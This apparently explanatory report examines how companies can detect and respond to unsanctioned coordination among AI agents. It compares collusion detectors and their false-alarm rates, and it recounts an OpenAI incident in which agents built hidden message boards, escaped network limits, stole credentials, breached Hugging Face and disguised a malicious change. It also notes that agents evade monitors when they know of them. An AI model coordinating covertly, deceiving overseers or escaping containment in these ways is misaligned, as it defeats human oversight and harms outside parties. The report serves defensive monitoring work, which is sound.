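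The language model readers also did much better after the vote (AUROC 0.97) than before it (0.67). AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After the vote, the readers had access to the result the colluders wanted, but by then it was too late to prevent it.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained detectors on the agents' activations, the numbers a model computes while it writes, instead of on their messages. Their best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on a card game in which players secretly signalled to each other. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs, even after seeing a few examples of collusion from another task. But activation detectors need access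 to every agent's model, so the manufacturer couldn't use one on the supplier's agent.

Mohsin and Rahman also found that such detectors mostly pick up whether an agent was told to collude, rather than whether it decided to. They added agents that received the instruction and refused. A detector built using Rose and colleagues' method couldn't tell these agents from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's own best detector caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, but it too relied mainly on the instruction. Another version, trained on agents that had all received the same instruction and freely chosen whether to follow it, caught 45%.

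A traffic monitor can make the same mistake by flagging every agent that receives a recruiting message, including those that refuse.

### How realistic are the tests?

| Detector | Test material | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four text rules | Synthetic messages | 26% | 10% |
| Behavioural check | Synthetic conversations | 80% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 as reader | Synthetic messages | 84% | 11% |
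| Skynet | Recorded agent runs | 89% | 0.9% |
| Best language model reader of committees | Simulated discussions | 25% | 1% |

The detectors were tested on different tasks, so the rates in the table can't be used to rank them. None of the tests used live A2A or MCP traffic, although Zhang and Yu's team designed Skynet to accept records from both. In the closest test, Sohail ran two standard intrusion detection tools on simulated MCP traffic, and they raised almost no alerts.

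The tests did better at using attacks the detectors hadn't seen. Skynet trained on no real attacks, and Mohsin and Rahman scored each discussion with detectors that had never seen its scenario or the wording of its instructions. Gosmar and Dahl didn't train their detectors on the test messages, but whoever wrote the attacks had the rules in mind.

Evidence on coordination that arises unprompted is scarce and mixed. Rose and colleagues found that detectors trained on instructed collusion worked only partly on agents that colluded without instructions. In one setting, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Mohsin and Rahman tested their activation detector on a different collection, in which agents colluded openly without being told to. The detector did no better than guessing, while a word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89.

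The agents on OpenAI's message board also wrote openly about what they were doing, so a language model reading the board would probably have noticed the attack on Hugging Face. That is little evidence of how well it would detect agents that coordinate silently.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 10 are unsanctioned. The base rate is then 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001%. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would raise:

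true alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about 0.1% of the alarms would be real. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, a day's alarms would take more than 800 hours, which is a full day's work for over 100 people. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f:

share of alarms that are real = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
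|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

Improving the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one true alarm every ten days, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.001% would remove 9,990 false alarms every day. Gemma 4's false-positive rate of 11.4% would produce 114,000 false alarms a day. Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer, since Gosmar and Dahl deliberately made their harmless messages difficult to classify. Even so, the rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 10,000 before half the alarms were real.

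### Judging whole tasks or groups

A company can reduce false alarms by having its detector make fewer judgements. Suppose the million exchanges belong to 50,000 tasks of 20 exchanges each, carried out by 1,000 groups of agents, and that all 10 unsanctioned exchanges belong to the same task. With the same 99% and 1% rates, the result depends heavily on whether the detector judges exchanges, tasks or groups.

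| Unit judged | Units a day | Bad units | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Task | 50,000 | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Group of agents | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 9% |

If the 10 exchanges were spread over 10 tasks instead, about 2% of the task alarms would be real.

The improvement depends on the detector keeping its 1% false-positive rate for a whole task. A monitor that judges each exchange separately at that rate, and flags any task containing a flagged exchange, would flag 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18% of harmless 20-exchange tasks, or about 9,000 a day. Larger units would probably also lower the detection rate by diluting the evidence. Ten bad exchanges are half of a 20-exchange task but only 1% of a group's 1,000 exchanges. Dilution would matter less for coordination on the scale of the OpenAI board.

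The monitor also has to decide which agents form a group. Among n agents, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, or 1,013 for 10 agents and more than a million for 20. Each group checked adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold has to account for the number of groups checked. An analyst can shorten the search by checking only agents that share a trace, a server or an unusual contact.

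Checking a task again after every message creates a similar problem, because a harmless task will eventually look suspicious by chance. Rose and colleagues describe a standard statistical solution, in which the monitor keeps a running total of the evidence. The total starts at 1, and each new observation multiplies it:

new evidence = old evidence × (chance of this observation if agents are colluding / chance if they aren't)

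The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate the company will accept per task. For α = 0.001%, the threshold is 100,000. Five observations in a row that are each ten times as likely under collusion as under harmless behavior would reach it, since 10⁵ = 100,000. With this threshold, a harmless task has at most a 0.001% chance of ever causing an alarm, however often the monitor checks. This holds only if the company knows how often harmless agents produce each observation, which requires a good baseline.

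### Combining signals

Requiring two detectors to agree can also reduce false alarms. If each has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent, both will flag a harmless exchange 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. The company would get about 100 false alarms a day instead of 10,000, and about 9% of its alarms would be real. If the second detector also flagged half of the harmless exchanges that the first one flagged, 5,000 false alarms a day would remain.

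Gosmar and Dahl's results show that real detectors' errors can be far from independent. The rules flagged 10% of the 500 harmless messages and Gemma 4 flagged 11.4%. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about 6 false alarms, but they shared 23. Both could easily flag a message that quotes an attack to warn about it.

Gemma 4 caught every attack that the rules caught. Requiring both to agree cut the false-positive rate from 11.4% to 4.6%, but it also cut the detection rate from 84% to 26%. Accepting an alarm from either raised the false-positive rate to 16.8% without catching any more attacks. Adding the rules and the behavioural check to Qwen3 8B, a more cautious model, raised the detection rate from 43% to 55% but also raised the false-positive rate from 2% to 12%.

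Combining signals should work better when they have different causes. A busy month-end raises message counts, fan-out and tool calls together, so alarms on all three may be no stronger evidence than an alarm on one. An instruction in a supplier's reply followed by a tool call outside the receiving agent's permitted job is stronger evidence, because a busy period wouldn't explain either.

### When the baseline is wrong

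A baseline describes one model doing one kind of work. If the manufacturer moves its purchasing agents to a new model, they may write longer messages or call more tools, and all of them could look abnormal at once.

Mohsin and Rahman found that their activation detector's threshold did not carry over reliably between the committee task and a code review task. The detector still ranked the cases well, with an AUROC above 0.96, but a threshold set for 1% false positives produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. Over a million exchanges, these rates would mean 25,000 or 40,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

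Changing the monitor's own model can also lower its detection rate. With the same thresholds, Gemma 4 caught 84% of attacks and Qwen3 only 43%. Most of Qwen3's shortfall came from a badly set threshold. When Gosmar and Dahl used half of the messages to choose a lower threshold for Qwen3, its detection rate on the other half rose from 40% to 69%, while its false-positive rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%.

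Resetting a detector's false-positive rate requires harmless traffic but no examples of collusion. A company can therefore run a new model on known tasks before releasing it, and keep a separate baseline for each model version.

But the company has to be sure the traffic is harmless. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes in the software repository in May, so a baseline recorded in June would probably have included the notes as normal. Skynet's 150 patterns cover an average of 30 training runs each, so just 30 similar bad runs, less than 1% of its training data, might form a "normal" pattern of their own. A baseline that updates itself every day can also absorb misconduct that grows slowly.

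Comparing what agents do with their permitted jobs avoids this problem, because the limits don't depend on past behaviour. If nobody has written the limits down, the company could record the baseline in a closed environment and have people read a random sample of the runs.

### When the monitor reads hostile text

A language model that monitors messages has to read text that may have misled other agents. That text could mislead the monitor too, either by giving it instructions or by making misconduct sound routine. The model that read the Hugging Face transcripts had a mild form of this problem, often adopting the agents' viewpoint.

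In Gosmar and Dahl's prototype, the monitoring model is allowed to return only a fixed set of risk scores, and the system treats a malformed answer as unresolved instead of harmless. This limits what a misled monitor can do, but hostile text could still lower a score. None of the five attack types in their test was aimed at the monitor, so the 84% detection rate doesn't show how well Gemma 4 would resist such an attack.

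Agents can also behave differently when they know about the monitor. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their messages and activations, the detection rate fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to avoid detection, it fell to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

A monitoring model should have no tools and no authority over other agents, so a message that misleads it can't make it act. Rule-based checks and counts should run alongside it because they can't follow instructions in the text they process.

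### What a convincing benchmark would contain

A benchmark for this kind of monitoring would need to test whether agents had permission, as well as whether their messages looked suspicious. Several of the requirements below adapt Mohsin and Rahman's checklist for collusion monitors.

| Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Complete A2A and MCP logs, with each agent's permitted job | Detectors that work only on chat transcripts |
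| Good and bad cases from the same tasks, models and systems | Detectors that recognise the dataset |
| Plenty of authorised coordination, including unusual work | Detectors that flag all teamwork |
| Agents that receive an invitation or instruction and refuse | Detectors that flag exposure |
| Scores from before the harm is done | Detectors that read the outcome |
| New attacks, and unprompted coordination | Detectors that know only planted attacks |
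| A model update partway through | Thresholds that hold for only one version |
| Attacks on the monitor itself | Results that hold only until agents learn of the monitor |
| A simple comparison based on message counts and lengths | Complex detectors that add nothing |

Mohsin and Rahman showed why detectors are worth comparing with a simple baseline. A basic classifier that used only message length, message count, speaking position and committee size separated colluders from ordinary members with an AUROC of 0.88. It scored 0.54, close to chance, at separating colluders from members that had received the same instruction but refused it.

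The benchmark should report detection rates at several very low false-positive rates, along with the delay before each alarm and the cost per million exchanges. Measuring false-positive rates that low takes far more harmless data than current tests contain. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless cases, its true false-positive rate is probably below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% would therefore take about 300,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman's largest set had 3,894, and Skynet's test had 562.

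Harmless traffic on that scale would have to come from companies that already run many agents, which would need to remove trade secrets before sharing it. Examples of unprompted coordination are harder to find. The published posts from the German wiki could supply some real cases, though they are not A2A messages or MCP calls.

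## What does protocol monitoring miss?

Protocol monitoring misses messages that agents send by other routes, any meaning that a message's words don't show, and whatever a remote agent does between accepting a task and returning a result. A company can partly fill each gap, but only with records that A2A and MCP don't provide.

### Channels outside the protocols

An off-protocol channel is any route agents use to exchange information outside the protocols meant for that purpose. The agents behind the attack on Hugging Face left messages for each other in Artifactory, the repository that supplied their software packages. Wijk and colleagues note that this took only the permissions needed to install a package. If OpenAI had kept a complete log of A2A messages and MCP calls, it would have found none of these messages there, unless the agents had reached their command line through an MCP tool,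 in which case the log would have included their commands.

The best way to catch coordination outside the protocol is to log every shared service that agents can write to and treat each one as a possible channel, including package repositories, caches, document stores and shared calendars. A service counts if one agent's actions there can change what another agent later reads.

A service's official purpose is a poor guide to whether it should be monitored. OpenAI intended the agents on the German wiki only to read the web, and it gave other agents a repository login to fetch software, but both groups found that they could also write. A company should therefore test what its agents can change.

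The log also has to cover more than uploaded files. In May, OpenAI's agents wrote their notes as text in files. By July, their messages were no longer in the files' contents, so a monitor built in May to read uploads would have missed the new board. Logging every field that a caller can influence is safer.

Agents sometimes create a channel without intending to. OpenAI found cases in training where an agent wrote a note into a shared service as a memory aid or to test the system. Other agents found the note, inferred that other agents were present and started to collaborate there. The first write may therefore be a useful warning. OpenAI dates the first file its agents wrote to Artifactory to 20 April, 22 days before the first request for help. An alarm on any agent that wrote to a service meant for fetching could have gone off on 20 April.

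By 20 July, the part of Artifactory that held the main July board contained about 20 million files and folders. Roughly 1.2 million of them, or 6%, were messages or fragments of files that agents were sending each other. Wijk and colleagues could find these with a simple text search because the agents started every message the same way. If the agents had been less consistent, their messages would have been harder to read, but their activity would probably have been just as easy to notice. On a first inspection, less than 5% of the remaining entries looked like ordinary use of the repository, so comparing the agents' activity with a baseline of normal use should have flagged it even if nobody could find the messages.

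Logging one service can also miss communication through others. OpenAI estimates that this part of Artifactory held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through the repository. The agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think these routes carried a small minority of the traffic, but no repository log would have recorded that traffic.

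A company can't log activity on a public website it doesn't own, but it can log what its own agents send there, and the site's owner may notice the result. According to Willison, a moderator on the German wiki cleaned up the agents' posts as spam on 2 June, two weeks before the number of edits rose sharply. The moderator could see the posts but had no records of the agents' runs, while OpenAI had those records but couldn't see the posts unless it checked its agents' outgoing requests.

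### Shorthand and concealment

People can have the full text of a message and still misunderstand it. During their first two visits to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a phase of a large project. On the third, they learned that it was an agent's name. They made this mistake even though they had access to the messages, many of the agents' transcripts and OpenAI's researchers. The agents also called each other "poisoned", meaning that an agent had already seen its answer by illegitimate means and expected the scorer to disqualify it.

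This was shorthand, and there is no sign that the agents used it to hide anything from people. Agents can conceal their actions in plain language. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and gave the change a false, harmless-sounding description. The summary that a language model wrote for the investigators did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A monitor that looks for strange language would flag the shorthand but miss the false description.

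Simulations by Emergence AI, a New York startup, suggest that agents can develop shorthand within days. Its experiment Emergence World 2 began on 29 June 2026 with eight simulated towns of ten agents each. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), the towns started out identical, and the agents had more than 120 tools for talking, voting, running code and transferring money. Seven towns ran on one model each and the eighth on a mixture. The researchers left the agents alone for the first few days, then staged three shocks: a phishing campaign, a false notice that lawmakers were planning to shut down leading AI projects, including the towns, and a tool for reading other agents' private diaries.

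La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* describes agents that adopted terms coined by other agents, though nobody had asked them to invent a language. In the GPT-5.5 town, agents used "clean null" 863 times for the verified absence of a signal. In the mixed town, agents used "cold read" 1,472 times for an independent check that settled a dispute. An outsider could learn these terms quickly, but other messages were harder to understand. A Claude agent wrote about a paper that had eaten three cold hands and become more honest each time. "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the message probably meant that three reviews had improved the paper.

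The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, which draws on Emergence's full report, reports that 40% of messages were opaque in the Gemini town, 35% in the GPT town and 30% in the Claude town. La Nación gives higher figures, up to about 55% for Gemini, which appear to be peaks. In the Qwen and Mistral towns, the share almost always stayed below 5%.

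These percentages come from other language models, which judged whether a technically trained observer could recover each message's general meaning. They don't come from people trying to read the messages. Only one town ran on each model alone, so the differences between models could partly be due to chance.

It is less clear whether the agents were hiding anything. Satya Nitta, Emergence's co-founder, sees clear evidence that they were trying to be less transparent, according to the Bulgarian article *Нова притеснителна симулация*. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) also reports the researchers' claim that agents tried to conceal their activities, though this may refer to their actions rather than their language. But as The Insider points out, Emergence's own report cautions that shared jargon doesn't by itself show deliberate concealment.

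The published terms fit shorthand better than concealment. Those that outsiders could decode had settled meanings, and several were about checking work or taking responsibility for a claim. The agents' styles also diverged, with GPT-5.5 agents dropping grammar and shortening their messages while Gemini agents became wordier. The evidence of concealment would be stronger if agents used more jargon when they discussed something forbidden or believed people were watching.

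Even innocent jargon is a problem for detectors. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World*, a paper on the earlier version of the platform, that tests lasting minutes or hours don't match the weeks or months agents may run. The longest conversations in Gosmar and Dahl's detector test had 12 turns, which left little time for a private vocabulary to develop.

The best way to handle jargon is to infer what a term means from what agents do after it is used. If agents nearly always carry out an independent check after one of them asks for a "cold read", the monitor can add that meaning to a glossary, and any case where they do something else is worth reviewing. A company can also ask a model that hasn't seen the earlier messages to paraphrase a sample of new ones. If the model starts to fail at this, the monitor is probably losing its ability to interpret the messages too,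 whether or not the agents are doing anything wrong.

Neither method helps much when agents use ordinary sentences as signals, because the messages contain no odd words to notice. In Rose and colleagues' card game, for example, a language model reading the transcripts missed nearly half of the colluding runs. A monitor then has to look for actions that are more coordinated than the messages can explain.

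### What happens inside a remote agent

A2A hides a remote agent's inner workings by design. Lotfi and colleagues explain that this protects companies' intellectual property but leaves the client unable to verify what the remote agent does with the data and credentials it receives. If the supplier's agent passed the manufacturer's order quantities to a competitor before confirming an invoice, the manufacturer's log would look the same as if the agent had only checked the invoice.

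The agent's owner therefore has to supply the information missing from the traffic. For the invoice check, the manufacturer would need a list of the tool calls the supplier's agent made and the messages it sent for the task, and a record of the job the supplier had permitted it to do at the time. The manufacturer has the most leverage to demand these records before any trade begins, when it can make them a term of the contract.

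The supplier could avoid revealing everything by running its own monitor and reporting only the results, or by letting an auditor both companies trust read the full record. The manufacturer could then check some entries against other companies' logs. If the supplier's agent claims to have asked the haulier about a delivery, the haulier should have a record of the question. But if the agent contacted nobody outside the supplier, the manufacturer has to trust the supplier's account. Depositing hashes would stop the supplier from rewriting old records, but not from leaving something out when it first makes them.

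The Hugging Face investigation provides little evidence about how well this would work, because one company held almost all the transcripts and chose to share them. A supplier whose agent has misbehaved may be much less willing to share its transcripts.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

Reasoning monitoring, in which a second model reads the text where an agent works out its next step, can help with all of these limits. An agent may mention a message board in its reasoning, whichever service hosts the board, and may explain what a coined term means. The owner of a remote agent can also monitor that agent's reasoning without showing it to the client.

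The agents in the Hugging Face case were often open in their reasoning. On discovering the board, one wrote, "We've found other agents!" Even agents that tried to falsify records of their actions seemed uninterested in disguising their thoughts, and Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. One possibility is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, so they may never have learned to worry about who reads it.

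OpenAI states that its present monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not check this claim, because confirming OpenAI's report was outside the scope of their investigation. OpenAI also acknowledges that hindsight has made it better at finding this type of behaviour in old transcripts. A monitor improved after an incident should detect that incident, so the harder test is whether it would detect the next one, and how many false alarms it would raise.

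The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but it is weaker than it sounds. The main board opened about two days before the breach, so the claim would be true even if the page had come a day after the agents began to coordinate, when the board would already have had thousands of messages.

Incomplete coverage was a large part of the problem in July. OpenAI already monitored reasoning, but mostly when its staff used models for coding, and the attack came from research runs. OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools.

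Reasoning may become harder to read as models change. OpenAI later reported that reasoning had become less monitorable in GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than those in the attack. A detection result from July's models may therefore not hold for their successors, so a company should measure detection again for each model.

Reviewing agents' actions gives some protection when their reasoning is unclear. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave transcripts from the incident to a model that reviews tool calls needing special permissions. The model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is another retrospective result from the company, but this kind of review depends less on agents being candid.

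A company that monitors agents' reasoning still needs protocol logs, because it normally can't obtain the raw reasoning of its trading partners' agents. Logs can also show when an agent's reasoning is incomplete. If the purchasing agent's reasoning mentions only an invoice but it has just messaged a rival supplier, a reviewer needs both records to notice the mismatch.

### Should companies give agents an approved channel?

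Google DeepMind's advice after its swarm experiment was to give agents "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels", as The Indian Express quotes it, because a ban would drive them to hidden ones. The argument needs four premises:

1. Agents that could use each other's help will find a way to communicate even if their operator tries to prevent it.
2. Agents with a useful approved channel will mostly use it instead of a hidden one.
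3. People or other agents can recognise misconduct on that channel.
4. Somebody can then stop it in time.

Every agent in the experiment had approved channels, so only OpenAI's incidents can support the first premise. OpenAI's agents built message boards although they were supposed to work alone, and they started a new one on 8 July, three days after the company took the compromised repository offline. But if OpenAI is right that this habit grew out of training with its official collaboration tool, approved channels helped create the demand for hidden ones, and agents that never learned to collaborate might not look for each other. OpenAI's agents also sought help largely because they had impossible tasks, so removing those tasks might reduce the demand without any new channel.

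Some evidence supports the second premise. DeepMind's cheating agents spread their trick through the shared library and private messages, both of which the researchers could read. However, these agents had little reason to hide, since cheating went unpunished. If monitoring an approved channel led to penalties, rule-breaking agents would have more reason to leave it. The advice may therefore work better for agents that are only seeking help than for those knowingly breaking the rules.

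The evidence supports the third premise fairly well. One agent, prover-beta, audited the library, found that the proofs were false and warned three others. Another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it and posted a public warning. But 62 of the 100 agents never noticed the flaw.

The fourth premise failed. The objectors "lacked operational enforcement tools", as Clark quotes the paper. They couldn't formally dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it, and nobody was reading their complaints. The researchers recommend graduated sanctions (penalties that grow with the offence) and ways for agents to resolve disputes. The experiment included neither, so it shows why such tools might be needed but not that they would work.

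The main objection to the advice is that an approved channel also speeds up misconduct. In DeepMind's experiment, other agents learned the exploit from the shared library, and the swarm cleared the remaining problems in 27 minutes. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something concerning. A warning that met that goal could still have arrived after the swarm had cleared the last problem.

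The Next Web argues the opposite, that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. This is only partly convincing. Isolation wouldn't have stopped the first agent that cheated, because it found the flaw before any other agent had used it. But the others would have had to find the flaw themselves, and many might not have. To settle the question, the researchers would need to repeat the experiment without the library and compare how many agents cheated and how many objected.

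An approved channel could perhaps keep the audit while slowing the spread. It could deliver questions and warnings immediately but hold anything that other agents can reuse, such as proofs, code or logins, until it passes a separate check. The channel could also let agents freeze a suspicious item while somebody reviews it. Both measures would slow honest work, and an agent could abuse the freeze to obstruct its rivals. Anderson expects it to be difficult to balance the benefits and risks of cooperation, and DeepMind's results give little guidance on how to do so. A company that opens such a channel would still need to log its other shared services, because the experiment doesn't show that agents with an approved channel avoid using the others.

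## What should happen after an alarm?

After an alarm, a company should save its records, find every agent involved, cut the agents off from one another, stop them if necessary, remove what they left behind and tell anyone affected. OpenAI's staff did most of this on 19 and 20 July 2026, but they had seen signs of the agents' coordination since late May.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's timeline gives times in UTC.

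| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No response reported |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to agents using the software repository as a board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
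| 4–6 July | The repository failed and a monitoring alert followed; responders found an unauthorised user account and add-ons that could run commands | Took it offline, revoked logins, blocked the known flaw and started a rebuilt copy |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by AI agents of unknown origin | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The security tool flagged unusual account activity around the repository | Began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
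| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face, disabled 311 repositories used for the board and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |

Detection worked three times before the attack on Hugging Face, once through staff and twice through monitoring software, but it failed during the attack. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, and no alert led to a response until 19 July. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running on these tests.

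On 27 June, responders correctly worked out that agents were using the repository as a board and as a route through the network, but they misjudged what this meant and let the test continue. The test measured hacking, so the agents' behaviour may have looked like part of the task. In early July, staff treated the problem as a break-in to a piece of software and repaired the software, but the agents had a new board within days.

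Escalation also failed, and a more accurate detector wouldn't have fixed that. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or its significance in early July, although responders had traced it a week earlier.

On 19 July, responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents took control of an underlying machine, created an administrator account and read 956 stored secrets. Some of those secrets were credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, so responders couldn't safely assume that their monitoring was still trustworthy.

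### A response sequence

The OpenAI case suggests six steps.

1. Preserve the records. Staff should copy logs, transcripts and shared files to a place the agents can't reach before changing anything. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, sets out early guidelines for this kind of work. They include write-once storage for transcripts, which accepts new records but doesn't allow edits, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports.
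2. Identify every agent reached. This includes agents that only read the messages, and any agents to which they later passed work. It is much easier if each instance has its own identity.
3. Suspend credentials and links. The company should revoke every login the agents were given, found or made, and block the routes between them. Disabling the 311 repositories and removing the 22 accounts belong to this step.
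4. Stop instances. Pausing is better than deleting, because an agent's working memory may be evidence. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the model family behind the attack, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. A company therefore needs a list of what it is running before an alarm comes.
5. Check shared memory, such as caches, saved notes and scheduled tasks. The signing material that agents reused on 19 July was in a cache, so stopping the agents that left it there hadn't removed the danger.
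6. Notify affected parties. These include the other principals in the delegation chain and the owners of any outside account the agents used.

In the earlier example, the supplier's agent got the manufacturer's purchasing agent, purchasing-01, to collect Norton Steel's prices. The manufacturer would save the 13 log records and search the logs of its other 49 purchasing agents for the same request. It would then suspend purchasing-01's credential, block the supplier's agent, pause purchasing-01 and remove the price list from any shared store. Finally, it would notify the supplier and Norton Steel.

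If agents are still causing damage, step 3 shouldn't wait for steps 1 and 2. Blocking a link usually destroys less evidence than shutting down a machine, and it is easy to reverse. Evidence can disappear before anyone responds. OpenAI's timeline records that programs and storage created by agents were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the tests. It does not record who deleted them. Continuously copying evidence to separate storage would protect against such deletions, whoever was responsible.

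### Pausing one agent or the whole group

Pausing a single agent causes little disruption and may be enough if that agent sent an unauthorised instruction that every other agent refused. Pausing one agent is unlikely to stop coordination that has already spread. When the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face stopped running on 12 July, other agents carried on.

Pausing everyone interrupts honest work, and most alarms may be false. A company can compare the costs. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the extra loss if the rest of the group keeps running, and C the cost of pausing it. Pausing the group is worthwhile if:

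p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose that pausing the other 49 purchasing agents for an hour costs $2,000 and would prevent a $100,000 loss if the alarm were real. Pausing them is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 2,000 / 100,000 = 2%. In the earlier example of a million exchanges a day, 9% of alarms were real with a 0.01% false-positive rate, which would justify the pause, but only 1% were real with a 0.1% rate, which wouldn't.

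As a middle course, the manufacturer can block contact among its agents and make their shared stores read-only, while each agent continues with its own invoices. This lowers C and still slows recruiting and message copying. It wouldn't stop an agent that can already do harm alone, so the manufacturer should still pause any agent holding stolen credentials.

The manufacturer can refuse requests from the supplier's agents and revoke their access, but it has to ask the supplier to pause them. A contract between the companies should therefore name someone at the supplier who can pause the agents at any hour.

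### OpenAI's new targets

In August, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This makes pausing the default when the evidence is unclear, which reverses the decision of 27 June.

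Under the targets, an hour can still pass between detection and a pause. In the earlier example, where each newly affected agent passes the copied message on once and affects two more, 127 agents would be affected by then. For fast-spreading messages, software should block the links immediately, and people should decide whether to stop agents.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers the company now uses to filter possible alarms. The first uses lightweight classifiers that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI accepts many false alarms from them to avoid missing real cases. Flagged traffic and a random 5% of the rest go to a language model, which reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions. An investigating agent can then read the monitored agent's full history. For sensitive work, a final automated check compares the transcript with network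 logs to determine whether to alert a person.

OpenAI replayed the July incident with these monitors running. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. No independent check of this result has appeared. It is also unclear which escape the figures count from. OpenAI's timeline puts the agents' first internet access at 00:06 on 8 July, more than three days before the breach. "More than 30 hours" fits better with a separate escape on the night of 9 July, more than a day after agents began posting on the new board. If the figures count from that later escape, the replay shows how quickly the monitors would have caught an escape, but it is little evidence of how quickly they would have caught the coordination before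 it.

A real incident in September gives better evidence. A model in a training run reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, well within the target for notice. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Detection was much faster than in July, and this time the stopping mechanism caused the delay. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

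OpenAI's answer to that failure, announced on 9 November, is a system described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each research job gets a unique ID.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or monitor has ordered the job to stop, the software refuses the request.

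The refusal takes effect within 35 seconds of the order. The delay exists because the system briefly stores earlier approvals to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused.

This is a sound design because it doesn't rely on the job to stop itself. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how many jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms. The 35 seconds also start only after a person or program has decided to stop the job.

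Control Room cuts off the model but can't undo what an agent has already started. In July, agents placed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the agents would have stopped new commands, but the script would have kept running until someone removed it. Because the July board connected agents from several test runs, responders would also have needed the ID of every job involved, which a traffic log could supply.

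Companies can rehearse their response to an alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes exercises in which teams of its strongest models try to escape or to contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. Measuring how long staff take to stop the models would test the response as well as the containment.

### How two companies matched their records

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could explain the July attack from its own records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described AI agents working across many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), but the company didn't know which model powered them. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but hadn't connected them to the break-in.

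Three details established the link. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in an account that agents had used to store files at an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also seen the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's software repository in its investigation.

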